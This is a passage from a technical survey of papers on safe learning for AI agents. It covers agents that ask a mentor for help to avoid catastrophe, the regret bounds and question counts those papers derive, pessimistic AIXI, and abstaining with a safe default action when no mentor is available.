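Local generalisation alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. If L = 1, the wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section, where it causes catastrophe with probability 0.00005. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 0.000025 each time, so its probability of avoiding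 catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any agent whose questions become rare, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable online, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension. The agent runs exponential weights over a finite set of candidate policies and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. Before it takes an action, it also checks whether the mentor took that action in an earlier situation close enough to the current one. If not, it asks the mentor.

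Exponential weights limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions in a million rounds when situations have one dimension (n = 1), each with a risk of at most 0.0001. The total added risk, or regret, is then about 0.01, and the agent asks the mentor roughly 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the same formulas give about 720,000 questions and a regret of 0.52, so the guarantee is of little use when situations have many dimensions.

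This approach suits tasks where a trustworthy person is available to act as the mentor, such as a backup driver in an automated car. The agent can only become about as safe as the mentor. If no one can do the task safely, Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid the application.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), adds rewards and lets each action affect which situations come next. In its example, an agent without help can only guess between two unknown actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. With a mentor, both the regret in rewards and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1 this is T^(3/4), or about 31,600 in a million rounds, ignoring constants.

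The proof uses the earlier guarantee against catastrophe. An agent that ends up in worse situations than the mentor can lose up to one unit of reward in each remaining round. If the total probability of this happening shrinks like T^(−1/4), the expected loss grows like T × T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4).

The paper counts questions and regret separately because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. It also states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Finding the candidate policies requires a lot of computation, and the agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

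*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies a pessimistic version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by Bayesian reasoning over possible environments. Once the agent expects high rewards, it avoids new situations where it cannot rule out low ones and leaves exploration to mentors. Its regret against the best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) for small ε, and it never takes unsafe actions of a simple kind that the mentors would never take.

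### Caution without a mentor

Help may not be available when the agent needs it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe default. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent learns about the policy only by following it. The policy is known to work well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that situation.

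They cite Neu and Zhivotovskiy's work as evidence that abstention helps when rewards are bounded, but note that it does not address irreparable errors. If rewards are unbounded, the loss from a single trial can outweigh everything else. Suppose a situation lies further than r from the familiar one with probability 1/r, for every r ≥ 1, and the policy's reward falls steadily with distance. The average distance is then infinite, so an agent that always tries the policy in the first round has infinite expected regret.

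Caution can also fail. If every situation is at distance T, the policy might earn 1 each time or lose an amount proportional to T on the first attempt. The agent can find out which only by risking that loss, but if it never tries the policy, it may miss a total reward of T.

Between these extremes, the agent can use the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and stop wherever it already has evidence of harm. The region is larger in longer games. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero, though the bound on this regret worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. This approach works only when doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot that can stop but not for an aircraft in flight.
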